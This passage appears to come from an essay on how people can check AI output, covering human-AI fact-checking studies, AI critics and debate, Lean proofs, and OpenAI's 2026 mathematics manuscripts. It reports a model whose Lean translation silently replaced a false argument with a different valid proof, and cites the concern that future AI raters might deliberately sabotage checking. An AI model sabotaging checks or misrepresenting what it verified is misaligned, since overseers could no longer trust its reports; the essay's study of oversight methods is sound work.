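In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had more success by dividing the work between people and an AI fact-checker. Both judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7% and a majority vote of raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

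When raters could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, the combined figure rose to 91.3%. This evidence made individual raters more accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly (79.3%, up from 71.3%) and did not measurably reduce their accuracy where the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were less accurate than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. The method depends on confidence scores that identify the AI's likely errors, which such scores often failed to do in Shi and colleagues' tasks.

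After more practice, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. The full display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were without help. A certificate that covers a person and a tool can therefore become outdated when the person improves, even if the tool and the model under review stay the same.

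### Critics, debates and smaller questions

An AI critic reads another system's output and lists its faults. The best code-reviewing agent that Yang and colleagues tested caught most of the known bugs, but it is less clear what a human reviewer adds. According to Shi and colleagues' review of earlier work, OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) made individual reviewers better at finding bugs, but reviewers who used it did no better than CriticGPT alone. AI critics that report more faults also tend to report more that don't exist, so people still have to recognise false criticisms.

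Someone also has to check the AI critic. Huyen gives the example of an application that an AI judge scores at 90% one month and 92% the next. The application may have improved, or a colleague may have changed the judge's instructions. Running both versions of the judge on the same cases would help show which happened, but competent people have to supply the correct verdicts for those cases.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to help people notice flaws by having an opponent point them out. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version in which raters saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate neither misled raters nor made them more accurate, and raters who saw only the evidence did significantly better.

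Perhaps the raters ignored the arguments. There was also only one round, so neither side could answer the other. Earlier experiments that Shi and colleagues review suggest that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a document the judge hasn't seen. Even then, the judge must know enough about the subject to tell whether an objection is decisive or just well worded.

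Breaking a task into parts is meant to replace a judgement that is too hard for people with several they can manage, but the AI may leave them little to do. On Shi and colleagues' questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters mostly read its suggestions.

The smaller questions can also leave out something important. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which splitting a task into smaller questions helped with factual and reading questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, and none of them led raters to consider whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Someone who understands the whole task therefore has to check that correct answers to the smaller questions would settle the whole question.

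### Tests and machine-checked proofs

A functional test runs the output and checks what it does. Huyen considers this the most reliable way to evaluate AI where it is possible. A programmer can test a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by entering 15 and 20 and checking whether it returns 5, without understanding how the program works. But the programmer has to know what the program should do, including in unusual cases, and a faulty test misleads people just as a wrong answer key does. Functional testing may not be possible for an essay or a piece of advice.

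A formal proof gives much stronger assurance. In mathematics, a person or an AI writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a computer accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. The check is equally strict throughout a long proof, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it.

Writing formal proofs used to take too long for most purposes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to write that proof in Lean, while OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, which is a guess, and it compares hours of human work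 with hours on an unknown number of computers. Even if people needed only a hundredth of the estimated time, the saving would be large.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. The manuscripts were organized into 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI included Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

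OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to prove correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

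If each group has one main result, about 216 of those results still need a person to check the argument. If each check took two weeks, one specialist would need more than eight years, and few people know enough about any one of the subjects to share the work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about a model's attempts at ten research problems, had already acknowledged that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

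Even when a result has a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean means the same as the theorem in words, and decide whether the result is new and worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

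The argument that a computer checks may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in the proof checker Lean, the model produced a different proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A reviewer who took this as a check of the original argument would have approved a false proof.

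Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean proof after checking its final statement, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step in the usual way.

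Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a specialist from checking a particular statement.

### Better reviewers or better checks

The worked scheme for 20 code reviewers would cost about $490,000 a year, which an employer could instead spend on tests, critics and formal proofs. Unlike a certificate, which loses value when a new model arrives, a correct formal proof stays correct. Automated checks can also handle much more output than people can. And if help from AI makes people correct fewer of its errors, certified reviewers may add little once their tools are better than they are. For work that a computer can check, such as proofs and well-specified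 code, these are good reasons to pay for automated checks first.

But all of these methods depend on competent people. A programmer decides what the code should do, a mathematician confirms what the Lean theorem means, and somebody has to settle the cases used to test a critic. If these people make mistakes, the method can give false assurance on a large scale. The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on its release similarly said that machine-generated arguments don't remove the need for human understanding and collective verification, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

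Much of what reviewers check can't be stated formally. For example, nobody can write "this discharge letter will make sense to a frightened patient" as a Lean theorem. Jain and colleagues write that future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the checking, so developers shouldn't fully trust them without better ways for people to monitor them.

Most employers should probably do both, but certify people for narrower jobs. A certificate might cover checking that Lean statements in number theory match the theorems they are meant to formalize. An examiner could test this by planting mismatches, such as by changing "for every number" to "for some number" or adding an assumption that isn't in the original theorem. No such certificate seems to exist yet.

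When nobody can judge the output in time and no automated check applies, neither kind of spending helps. The employer can wait, use the output only where an error would do little harm, or not use it.

### Questions of value

Jain and colleagues give another reason to keep people involved, which would hold even if AI outperformed them at every factual task. People's values keep changing, and the researchers doubt that AI will work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. They argue that humans are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of preference. They expect people's role to change, for example from rating individual answers to writing the rules that AI raters apply.

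This is right about a person's own preferences. A patient is the authority on whether she would accept months of nausea for a chance of living longer. But her answer is meaningful only if the treatment has been described to her correctly, and checking that description is a factual task that AI may do better than she can. She also speaks only for herself, so the argument doesn't make a paid rater an authority on what other patients want. To learn that, a developer would have to ask a representative group of patients, including people who would fail a test of their ability to find errors.
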